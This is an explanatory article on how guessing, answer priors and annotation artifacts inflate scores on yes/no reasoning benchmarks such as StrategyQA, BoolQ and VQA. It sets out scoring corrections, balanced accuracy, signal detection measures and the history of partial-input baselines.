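# Guessing and answer bias in yes/no reasoning benchmarks such as StrategyQA

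## What a guess earns on a yes/no test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which researchers use to compare AI models. Models are usually scored on accuracy, the share of questions they answer correctly. Yes/no reasoning benchmarks ask questions that take several steps of reasoning but grade only the final yes or no. The main example here is StrategyQA, a 2021 set of 2,780 such questions, including "Is a platypus immune from cholera?" A program can grade each answer by comparing one word with the key. But a model that guesses at random has an even chance of being right, and a correct guess earns as much credit as a reasoned answer.

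*Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) reviews 258 sources and identifies 21 different scoring rules. It traces one remedy for guessing on true-false tests back to 1920. Much of the arithmetic developed for school tests applies unchanged to language models.

### Where unearned points come from

A model can score points on a yes/no test without doing the reasoning by guessing at random, favouring the more common answer, using cues in the wording, or remembering the answers.

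Flipping a coin scores about 50% on any yes/no test. Ordinary grading encourages guessing because a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

When one answer is more common than the other on a yes/no test, a model can score above 50% by always giving that answer. The resulting accuracy is called the majority baseline, and it depends on the base rate, the share of questions whose correct answer is yes (or no). *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), the paper that introduced StrategyQA, reports that 46.1% of the benchmark's 490 test questions have the answer yes, so always answering "no" scores 53.9%. A model can benefit from this imbalance without knowing the base rate.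 Many models have an answer prior, a tendency to say yes or no regardless of what the question asks, and this raises their score if it happens to favor the more common answer. Some evaluations therefore test a constant answer as a control. For example, *Do LiDAR Language Models Really Understand Spatio-temporal Relationships?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about laser scans of their surroundings, uses a constant "No" on its binary questions.

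Wording cues come from the people who write the questions. Suppose writers tend to use the word "ever" in questions whose answer is no. The word is then an annotation artifact, a pattern in the writers' wording that predicts the answer. The rule "if the question contains 'ever', say no" is a shortcut, a rule that gets benchmark answers right without the reasoning the benchmark is meant to test.

If a model's training text included the test questions and their answers (researchers call this contamination), the model may reproduce the answers from memory without following a guessing rule.

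The rest of this section deals mostly with coin-flipping and leaning, because their effects can be calculated. The formulas below count points earned from cues or memory as knowledge. Suppose a test has 100 questions, half with the answer yes, and 18 of the 20 questions containing "ever" have the answer no. A model that says no to these 20 and flips a coin on the other 80 will average 58 points. Leaning can't raise the score on this test because yes and no are equally common, but the standard correction for guessing would still count 16% of the answers as known. Finding points earned from cues or memory takes experiments on the questions themselves.

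### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a test has 60 questions whose correct answer is yes and 40 whose correct answer is no, and a model can answer 30% of each kind without guessing. It earns 30 points this way, 18 from the yes questions and 12 from the no questions, and can only guess on the other 70.

If it flips a coin on those 70, it gets 35 of them right on average and scores 65%. To work backwards from the score to the knowledge, write *k* for the known share. The model earns *k* outright and half of what remains:

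accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = (1 + *k*)/2

and therefore

*k* = 2 × accuracy − 1.

On a two-option test, the corrected score is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is accuracy, so an accuracy of 0.65 becomes 0.30. School examiners knew the same formula as "right minus wrong". Guesses on such a test are wrong as often as they are right, on average, so subtracting the wrong answers removes the lucky ones. For questions with more options, the penalty shrinks to 1/(*C* − 1) of a point per wrong answer, where *C* is the number of options. Kanzow and colleagues date that version to 1924, and it is still in use. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how AI models understand works of art, rescales its scores by (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the chance level, and with two options this reduces to 2*a* − 1. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests models on industrial machinery, gives the reason that a model "has demonstrated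 nothing" if it scores 0.5 where chance is one half.

Frary (1988) points out in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* that when nobody leaves a question blank, scores corrected for guessing are a linear function of raw scores. Language models graded only right or wrong have no reason to leave blanks, so the correction changes their scores but not their order on a leaderboard.

If the same model guesses yes on all 70 questions it cannot answer, it gets 42 of them right and its score rises to 72%. The correction turns this into 44%, although the model can still answer only 30% of the questions without guessing. If it guesses no on those 70 instead, it scores 58%, which the correction turns into 16%.

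| | Coin on the rest | Yes on the rest | No on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, of 60 yes-correct | 39 | 60 | 18 |
| Right, of 40 no-correct | 26 | 12 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 72% | 58% |
| 2 × accuracy − 1 | 30% | 44% | 16% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Leaning towards an answer with base rate *p* adds (1 − *k*)(*p* − ½) to the accuracy, here 7 points, and the correction then doubles this error. Comparing the score with the majority baseline works rather better. *Do LiDAR Language Models Really Understand Spatio-temporal Relationships?* states for multiple choice that a model's score can differ from that of a constant answer only through the questions where the model answers differently, and the same holds for yes/no questions. The yes-leaning model answered no 12 times and was right each time, which accounts for the entire difference between the 60% baseline and its score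 of 72%.

Balanced accuracy, in the last row of the table, removes the reward for leaning toward one answer. It is the average of the accuracy on yes-correct questions and the accuracy on no-correct questions. The yes-leaning model gets 100% on the first and 30% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 65%. If a model says yes to a fraction *g* of the questions it does not know, it gets *k* + (1 − *k*)*g* of the yes-correct questions right and *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *g*) of the no-correct ones. The average is again (1 + *k*)/2, whatever the value of *g*. Applying the old correction to balanced accuracy instead of accuracy therefore gives 30% in all three columns.

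In medical testing, that corrected figure is called Youden's *J*. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing "judges", the models that grade other models' output, and one of its cases shows how badly plain accuracy can rank them. Two judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contained one. The judge that caught 76% of the violations had an accuracy of 0.85, while the one that caught 57% had 0.90 because it raised fewer false alarms among the many harmless responses. Balanced accuracy ranks the first judge higher, at 0.81 against 0.75. A program that never reported a violation would have had an accuracy of 0.917, higher than either judge.

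An average accuracy of 65% may mean 65% on both questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no, or 100% on one group and 30% on the other. Some recent work therefore reports the lower of the two accuracies, called the competence floor, alongside the average.

In 1942 Cronbach proposed a scoring rule for true/false exams that came close to a correction for answer priors. It deducts 62/38 of a point for a true statement marked false but only 38/62 for a false statement marked true. A student who marks "true" 62% of the time when guessing therefore has an expected score of zero from guessing on either kind of statement. Kanzow and colleagues reject the rule because recognising true statements and recognising false ones matter equally. That is a fair objection to using it for grading, but the arithmetic is sound for estimating what a person with a known leaning knows. The rule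 requires the right leaning for each person, whereas balanced accuracy can be calculated without it.

### What the correction assumes

Every calculation so far has assumed that a test-taker either knows the answer to a question or knows nothing about it. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". People, and presumably models, often have partial knowledge, which doesn't settle the answer but makes a guess better than chance. *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* reports an experiment that showed this. Its 25 participants tried twice to recall each answer and then had to pick it from a set of options. When they had failed to recall an answer both times, they picked the right option 33.7% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. The correction for guessing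 would count this as knowing about 12% of those answers, even though the participants couldn't recall any of them.

On tests with several options, partial knowledge usually means being able to rule some of them out. Frary gives the example of a student who answers 15 four-option questions by eliminating one wrong choice on each and guessing among the other three. On average the student gets 5 right and 10 wrong, and the formula gives 1⅔ points instead of the intended zero. With two options, ruling one out is the same as knowing the answer, so partial knowledge can only be a hunch that is right more often than not.

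The same corrected score can come from knowing some answers fully or from guessing better than chance on many. A model that is unsure of every answer but guesses right 65% of the time has a corrected score of 30%, the same as a model that knows 30% of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. The 72% accuracy in the earlier example could likewise come from a model that knows 30% of the answers and guesses right on 60% of the others (30 + 42 points). The 7 points above random guessing would then reflect partial knowledge rather than a lean toward one answer. Balanced accuracy keeps these points (it is also 72% if the guesses are equally accurate on yes and no questions), although it removed the 7 points that came from leaning. Neither measure shows how many answers a model fully knows, so it is safer to read 2 × accuracy − 1 as accuracy rescaled so that chance is zero and a perfect score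 is one.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments under uncertainty, assumes that an observer has some amount of evidence for yes on each question. The evidence tends to be stronger when the correct answer is yes than when it is no, but the two distributions overlap. The observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion, and its position reflects how ready the observer is to say yes. Sensitivity is the distance between the two distributions, which measures how well the observer can tell yes cases from no cases.

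Both can be worked out from two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of yes-correct questions on which the observer says yes, and the false-alarm rate *FA* is the share of no-correct questions on which it also says yes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

criterion *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*FA*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the center of the bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *c* is positive when a model leans toward no and negative when it leans toward yes. The coin-flipping model above has *H* = 0.65 and *FA* = 0.35, so its *d′* is 0.77 and its *c* is 0.

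Dong and colleagues found two real models whose criteria differ much as those in the table's columns do. On a benchmark for judging whether a situation calls for a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. The first rarely uses the tool even when it should, and the second uses it on most examples, including many where it should not, so a fix for one would make the other worse. A criterion doesn't distinguish between causes, since a model may demand strong evidence before it says yes or may just prefer the word "no". Nor can a criterion explain performance below chance. Laubrock (2026) argues in *Represented but misread*, which covers models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, that a bias moves the threshold equally for all texts, so negative sensitivity has to mean that the evidence itself points to the wrong answer.

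*d′* and *c* have no finite value for the yes-leaning model, because its hit rate is 100% and z(1) is infinite. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) handles extreme rates with a common correction that adds half a case to each count and one to each total. This makes the model's hit rate 60.5/61 and its false-alarm rate 28.5/41, so *d′* is about 1.89 and *c* about −1.46. The criterion has shifted toward yes, as it should. But *d′*, which is meant to measure sensitivity separately from bias, is more than double the coin-flipper's 0.75 under the same correction, even though by construction the two models differ only in how they guess.

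This is a disagreement between two theories of what a guess is. If a model either knows an answer or has no information about it, it can say yes whenever it doesn't know and still correctly answer the 12 questions it knows to be no. If evidence is graded, lowering the threshold far enough to catch every yes case should let nearly all the no cases through as well, so an observer who catches the first without accepting the second must have good evidence. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate under either theory, but under the graded theory it depends on the observer's leaning toward yes or no. For example, an observer with a *d′* of 0.77 would have a balanced accuracy of 65% with a neutral criterion but only 59% with a criterion of −1.

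Among these sources, the best direct test of which theory fits comes from mice. LaMagna, Umino and Solessio (2024), in *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, trained seven mice to poke their noses into one hole if they had seen a dim flash and another if they had not. Estimates of the faintest visible flash that used the correction for guessing varied 13-fold between animals and correlated strongly with each animal's bias toward one answer, whereas estimates from *d′* varied sixfold and were independent of that bias. This favours graded evidence, at least for vision. For language models, the simple formulas are approximate because they require the two distributions to have equal spread, and in Cacioli's tests of three small models the spread was unequal in all 42 conditions. A sensible report would give the two accuracies separately so that readers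 can compute whichever measure they trust.

### Sampling error

The calculations above give average scores, but a score on a finite test varies by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy *s* on *n* independent questions as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), with a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. On StrategyQA's 490 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.26 points and a margin of about 4.4 points. The always-no program's score of 53.9% is within that margin of 50%, and a coin-flipping model would score at least that high in about one run in twenty.

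Correcting for guessing doubles the margin of error, to almost 9 points on the known share. Splitting the test also widens the margin. For scores near 50%, it is 6.5 points on the 226 questions whose answer is yes and 6.0 on the 264 whose answer is no. The formula fails at the extremes, giving the yes-leaning model's 60 out of 60 a margin of zero, which can't be right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time on tests of 100 questions. They recommend several replacements, including the Wilson interval, which runs from 94% to 100% for 60 out of 60.

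If an analyst has only the total scores of two models near 50% on the same 490 questions, the gap between them must exceed about 6.3 points to fall outside the 95% margin of error. Miller advises comparing the models question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the difference falls to 4.4 points. Related questions widen the margin, since ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten about different things. On one reading test, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one. Related questions should have little effect on StrategyQA's test portion, as its 490 questions start from 442 different Wikipedia terms.

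## Models that answered without the evidence, 2016–2019

Researchers can check whether a benchmark rewards shortcuts by hiding the material its questions are about. For a benchmark about photographs, they can train and test a model on the questions alone. Such a model is called a partial-input baseline, and any accuracy it achieves above the majority baseline must come from the wording of the questions or from general knowledge. In the late 2010s, partial-input baselines did surprisingly well on several widely used benchmarks, including some with only two possible answers.

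### Yes/no questions about pictures

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, studied yes/no questions about clipart scenes. A program that always answered yes scored 68.7%. Another program, which gave the most common answer in the training data to questions starting with the same four words, scored 75.1%. A neural network that read the whole question but never saw the scene scored 78.9%. The best network that saw the scenes scored 79.2%, only 0.3 points more.

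*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in questions about photographs. For questions that began "Do you see a…", answering yes without reading further was right 87% of the time. Yes was right 98% of the time for "Is there a clock", while 69% of questions beginning "Is the man standing" had the answer no. The people who wrote the questions could see the pictures, and people rarely ask about a clock tower unless the picture shows one. The same habit made no the answer to nearly all clipart questions beginning "Are there leaves on", because people mentioned leaves only when the trees were bare.

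Making yes and no equally common across the whole test would not have solved this, because the clock questions and the standing questions could average out to 50% yes while the answers in each group stayed predictable from the opening words. Balanced accuracy does not reveal the problem for the same reason. Goyal and colleagues concluded that each question needed to appear with both answers.

### Image pairs with opposite answers

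Zhang and colleagues asked online workers to edit each clipart scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Photographs are harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues showed workers the 24 most similar photographs in the collection and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, sometimes because the alternative is rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of questions, a second group of workers gave the new photograph the same answer as the original, so the dataset was much better balanced, but not perfectly.

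A model that sees only the question must give the same answer to both images in a pair, so it gets one right and one wrong, and scores zero if a point requires both to be right. On the clipart pairs, two networks that could see the scenes but had trained on the original, unbalanced questions scored 3.2% and 9.8%. Guessing at random for each scene would have scored 25%, and the networks did worse because they mostly gave both scenes in a pair the same answer. After training on paired scenes, they scored 23.1% and 34.7%.

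On yes/no questions about photographs, the model that had won the 2016 challenge for this task fell from 81.2% to 70.4% when Goyal and colleagues tested it on the balanced set. A second model fell from 80.0% to 67.6%. Some of the drop probably came from harder questions rather than lost shortcuts, since the paired photographs look alike. But retraining the first model on a balanced set of the original size raised its score to 74.9%, and retraining it on the full balanced set, about twice as large, raised it to 77.4%. At least part of the drop therefore came from training on the unbalanced questions.

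### Yes-leaning on NaturalBench

Later benchmarks had the same problem. *NaturalBench* (2024) reports that in MMStar's yes/no questions, the correct answer was yes three times as often as no, even though MMStar's makers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. The researchers also trained the language model GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers from half of each of six older benchmarks, without any images. On the other half, it scored far above chance and sometimes matched a vision model trained with the images.

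Each item in NaturalBench has two photographs and two questions. The answer to each question differs between the photographs, and the two questions have different answers for each photograph. The strictest score awards a point only when all four answers are correct, which random guessing would achieve on one yes/no item in sixteen. GPT-3.5 without images still scored at chance after training on half of the items.

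In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) used NaturalBench to test three families of vision-language models: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2VL and Qwen2.5VL. All three were biased towards "yes", even on questions where the correct answer was "no". The researchers attribute this to training data with mostly affirmative answers. They retrained the models on 30,000 pairs of correct and subtly wrong answers, with "yes" and "no" equally common among the yes/no questions. The retrained models tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", which is also a bias because NaturalBench balances the two answers.

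The gains in score were small. Qwen2.5VL-7B went from 32.0 to 32.8, and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA gained the most, going from 14.9 to 18.2. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change in answers to better perception and reasoning, but such small gains suggest that much of the change was a shift in the models' criterion for choosing an answer.

### Hypothesis-only tests

Researchers found similar problems in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis may follow from it ("There are animals outdoors"), contradict it ("The pets are sitting on a couch") or do neither. To build the largest datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed online workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

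A model should not be able to judge the relation between two sentences from only one of them. To test this, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, removed every premise from the training and test data. They then trained a simple classifier, which treats a sentence as a collection of words and word pairs, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It got 67.0% right on the SNLI test set, where the majority baseline is 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it got 53.9% and 52.3%, against a baseline of about 35%.

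Workers took shortcuts when writing the sentences. To contradict a premise, they added a negation or said that someone was sleeping. To write a hypothesis that followed from the premise, they replaced "dog" with "animal", and to write one that neither followed from the premise nor contradicted it, they often added a purpose or a cause. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers learned some of these habits from the dog example above, which appeared in their instructions. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly a word indicated a label by calculating the share of its occurrences that had that label. In their SNLI counts, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in contradictions, and 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions.

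Poliak and colleagues ran the hypothesis-only test on ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. Five of the ten have only two labels, roughly "follows" and "does not follow", so they closely resemble yes/no tests.

| Dataset | Labels | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| SPR | 2 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | 2 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| FN+ | 2 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
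| ADD-1 | 2 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The gains had different causes. In FN+, a program created the hypotheses by swapping words in the premise, and many of the false ones were ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations". SPR contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues treat such cases as a separate category, because knowing that experts are sentient and campaigns are not is part of understanding language.

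Gururangan and colleagues tested whether ordinary models depended on the cues by splitting the test questions into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three strong models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. That seems right, but the 72.7% score is also evidence that the model used the premises, because following the classifier's cues would have given the wrong answer to every hard question.

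Deleting the easy questions doesn't remove the artifacts. If a designer throws out every contradiction containing "no", the word appears mostly in the other two classes and becomes a cue for them. Having language models write the sentences doesn't help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on SNLI that saw only the hypothesis scored 72% on SNLI's test questions and 88% on questions written by GPT-4.

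### The word "not"

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a benchmark in which each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two further statements, called warrants. The task is to choose the warrant that connects the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim.

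BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 77% in the best of 20 training runs, three points below people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao looked at the questions it found easy and noticed that it was using cue words, especially "not". They describe a cue with three quantities:

applicability *α* = the number of questions in which the cue appears in exactly one of the two warrants

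productivity *π* = the share of those questions in which the warrant with the cue is correct

coverage *ξ* = *α*/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions in the dataset

With two options, a cue is useful if its productivity is above one half. Over the whole dataset, "not" has 64% coverage and 61% productivity. A program that picked the warrant with "not" wherever only one warrant contained it, and otherwise flipped a coin, would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. On the test questions alone, the productivity is only 52%, and the program would score under 52%. So "not" alone cannot explain BERT's 77%. Niven and Kao found many weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "are", which a model could combine.

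To estimate the combined effect, Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants without the claim or the reason, which leaves no argument to complete. Its best run still scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% to reach 77%. This sum is unreliable because it compares best runs. In the median run, adding either one lowered BERT's score, from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason and 50.3% with the claim.

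Niven and Kao's second experiment is much more convincing. For every question, they added a copy with the claim negated. When "Google is not a harmful monopoly" becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the other warrant becomes the correct one. Each warrant is then correct in one version and wrong in the other, so any rule that looks only at the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original questions and tested on this set, scored 53% in its best run and about 50% on average. Niven and Kao concluded that it had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

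In a footnote, the researchers report that BERT rose above chance again when they also trained it on mirrored questions. They attribute this to patterns that involve the claim and the warrant together. Mirroring cancels cues within the warrants but not these combined patterns.

### Questions people really ask

The question writers in visual question answering could see the answers, and the workers who wrote hypotheses knew which label they were writing for. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) avoided both problems by collecting about 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that answers it. Even so, the answer to 62.3% of the training questions is yes, and always answering yes scores 62.2% on the development questions and 62.3% on the test questions. Other researchers later altered BoolQ questions to flip their answers.

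Clark and colleagues sorted 200 of the questions by hand:

| Type | Example | Questions | Answer yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Is thread seal tape the same as Teflon tape? | 29 | 55.2% |
| Existence | Is there any dollar bill higher than a 100? | 29 | 69.0% |
| Event | Did the great fire of London destroy St. Paul's Cathedral? | 23 | 73.9% |
| Other general fact | Is there such thing as a dominant eye? | 59 | 62.7% |
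| Other fact about one entity | Is the Arch in St. Louis a national park? | 60 | 63.3% |

These groups are small, and the 19-point gap between events and definitions has a 95% margin of error of about 25 points, so it could be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, yes is the more common answer for every type, so guessing from the type alone would be no more accurate than always guessing yes.

BoolQ's wording also offers few clues to the answers. BERT scored 64.5% from the question alone and 66.7% from the passage alone, while the best system in the paper read both and scored 80.4% on the test questions. A benchmark can therefore have a lopsided base rate but few annotation artifacts.

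Other datasets have a larger share of yes answers. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues, 2021) reports that 80% of the answerable yes/no questions in TyDi QA, a multilingual dataset, have the answer yes. Among the English ones, the answer is yes for 404 of 502 in the training set (80%) but 52 of 77 in the development set (68%). Clark and colleagues also found 80% yes in QuAC, whose question writers could not see the text that contained the answers, so seeing the evidence can't be the only cause of the imbalance.

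Two other causes seem likely, although both are inferences from how researchers gathered the questions. First, people tend to ask about things they already have some reason to believe. Someone who types "Is Tim Brown in the Hall of Fame?" has probably heard that he might be. Second, BoolQ includes a question only if an annotator finds a passage that answers it, and Clark and colleagues note that the passages rarely contain negation. A passage can support yes by stating the fact, but to support no, it usually has to state something else that rules the fact out. Where no such statement exists, the annotator may discard the question as unanswerable.

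### What a partial-input score can prove

A high partial-input score shows that a model can answer many of the questions without the withheld material. The score doesn't identify the cue the model used, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out. It also doesn't show that models given the full input rely on that cue, a distinction that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes in its study of models that judge where other models went wrong. To test for that reliance, researchers have to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes too. The paired images made this test possible for pictures. Srikanth and Rudinger proposed a similar test for premises in 2022, according to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023).

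A low score from a model that sees only part of the input doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The pair A and B meant that the hypothesis followed from the premise, A and F meant that it contradicted the premise, and A and D meant neither. Every code word occurred equally often with all three labels, so neither sentence's code word revealed the label by itself. A model that saw both could answer every question correctly without understanding English.

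Feng and colleagues then looked for such combinations in the real SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% from the hypotheses alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of each premise, solving about 15% of the questions it had previously missed. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the single word "camera", it correctly chose contradiction, apparently because the children near cameras in the training captions were smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person, though that is debatable in this example, since children do tend to smile for cameras.

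The meaning of a high score also depends on what the researchers withheld. A question about a particular photograph should need that photograph. If a model can answer "Is there a black giraffe in the image?" by knowing that giraffes are usually brown, the question is a poor test of vision. A passage, by contrast, often states general facts that a model may have learned in training. "Are there blue whales in the Atlantic Ocean?" has the same answer with or without the Wikipedia article. BERT scored only 64.5% on BoolQ questions alone, so neither cues nor recalled facts can have helped it much. If a newer model scored 85% without the passages, the score could come from recalled facts, cues or both.

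## How StrategyQA tried to block guessing, and what its first results showed, 2021

StrategyQA's designers knew about these problems and tried to prevent them while collecting the questions. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* describes their precautions and the first models' scores. Those scores are hard to interpret because StrategyQA gives a model only the question, so researchers can't look for shortcuts by withholding a picture or a premise, as they can with benchmarks that use pictures or sentence pairs.

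### From a Wikipedia title to a question

StrategyQA's designers wanted questions that don't state the reasoning steps needed to answer them. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" requires the reader to work out that the relevant comparison is between Aristotle's lifetime and the laptop's invention, whereas "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" states that comparison. As a rule of thumb, a question counts as implicit if describing its steps takes content words that the question doesn't contain. Each question also had to need at least two steps, have a clear answer (unlike "Does chocolate taste better than vanilla?") and rest on facts in Wikipedia, which is unlikely to record whether Justin Bieber owns a Zune.

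Online workers built each example in stages. The first worker saw the title of a popular Wikipedia page, such as "silk", a short description of it, and an answer, either yes or no. The worker then wrote a question about the term with that answer and listed the facts needed to reach it. In earlier multi-step benchmarks, workers had often written questions while looking at whole passages and reused many of the passages' words, which made the answers easier to find. The title and short description gave StrategyQA's workers little text to copy.

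The assigned answer was random, but weighted towards whichever answer was rarer among the questions collected so far. The finished set is 46.7% yes, so favoring no gains a model little, but models may still do it. Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, found that ChatGPT wrongly answered no 614 times and yes 77 times on StrategyQA's 2,290 training questions.

A second worker wrote the decomposition, the list of simpler questions whose answers together settle the original one. This worker saw the question, the answer and the first worker's facts, and named a Wikipedia page likely to answer each step. Three more workers then independently searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered the steps. The Allen Institute for AI, the research institute that hosts the dataset, gives the example "Can sunlight travel to the deepest part of the Black Sea?", whose answer is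 no:

| Step | Where workers found evidence | Answer, from the writer's facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the maximum depth of the Black Sea? | "Black Sea" | 2,212 meters |
| 2. How deep can sunlight penetrate a sea? | "Deep sea" (one worker), "Photic zone" (two workers) | 1,000 meters |
| 3. Is #1 less than #2? | None needed | No |

The signs #1 and #2 stand for the answers to the earlier steps. A complete example cost $4.

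### Eight models as gatekeepers

StrategyQA also used adversarial filtering, which rejects candidate questions that existing models already answer correctly. Eight versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, tried to answer every new question. Five stayed fixed, and the designers rejected a question as too easy if at least four of them got it right. The designers kept training the other three on the accepted questions, updating them after every 1,000. They also rejected a question if all three of these models got it right, because it probably resembled earlier ones.

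StrategyQA uses retrained solvers because a fixed filter can create new cues. Suppose the fixed solvers always agree with each other, do no better than chance, and answer yes to 80 of 100 questions beginning with "Can". If half of the 100 questions have the answer yes, the solvers correctly answer 40 of the 50 yes questions and 10 of the 50 no questions. The filter rejects those 50 questions, leaving 10 with the answer yes and 40 with the answer no. Answering no to every remaining "Can" question would then be 80% accurate. A solver trained on the accepted questions can learn this shortcut and help reject later questions that follow it.

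Workers wrote 6,140 candidate questions, and the solvers filtered out 3,305 of them, or 54%. Other workers marked 55 of the remaining 2,835 as having a wrong answer, which left 2,780. But 54% is not the share of questions that were too easy, because solvers can be right by luck. If all eight had flipped coins independently, the chances would have been:

at least four of five right = (5 + 1)/32 = 18.75%

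all three right = 1/8 = 12.5%

question rejected = 1 − (1 − 0.1875)(1 − 0.125) ≈ 29%

Coin-flipping solvers would therefore have rejected about 1,775 of the candidates, more than half as many as the real solvers did.

The real solvers were not independent. Three of the five fixed solvers had counterparts in the retrained group that started from the same training datasets. Four of the fixed solvers had trained on BoolQ, and all eight solvers shared RoBERTa's original training, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. This overlap could raise or lower the 29% figure. Coin-flippers would have rejected 22% of the questions if the three retrained solvers had always matched their fixed counterparts, and 50% if all eight had always given the same answer. The overlap also makes it uncertain how accurate the real solvers were. To reject 54% of the questions, independent solvers would have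 had to be right about 63% of the time, while solvers that always agreed would have needed to be right only 54% of the time.

Filtering also makes the solvers look worse than they are. Eight independent coin-flippers would be right on only about 42% of the questions that pass the filter, because it removes the questions on which they were luckiest. A RoBERTa model's low score on StrategyQA is therefore partly a result of the filtering, and doesn't prove that the questions need reasoning.

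Filtering with weak models also doesn't stop stronger models from finding shortcuts. Feng and colleagues give the example of SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark whose designers chose its answer options to defeat a group of simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model, then solved it easily. They warn that such filtering may produce datasets "just difficult enough to fool the baselines".

### Cues from writing to an assigned answer

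Telling writers which answer to aim for can affect their style. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, studied a benchmark in which a model reads the first four sentences of a story and picks the right ending from two. The same worker had written both endings, so differences in style between workers could not reveal the answer. Even so, a simple classifier could tell right endings from wrong ones 64.5% of the time without the story, using only sentence length, short strings of characters, and word sequences in which labels such as "noun" replaced the content words. Given both endings to compare, it picked the right one 72.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

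The wrong endings were slightly shorter and had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". The benchmark's makers had tried nine baselines, all of which scored close to chance, and had reasonably concluded that the task needed real understanding.

StrategyQA's writers could have left similar traces. A writer who needs a question with the answer no can pair the term with something that obviously doesn't belong with it, like Aristotle and a laptop, but a yes question requires a connection that holds. If many writers work this way, a model can do well by answering no whenever two things rarely appear together in text, and it doesn't need to compare any dates to get the Aristotle question right.

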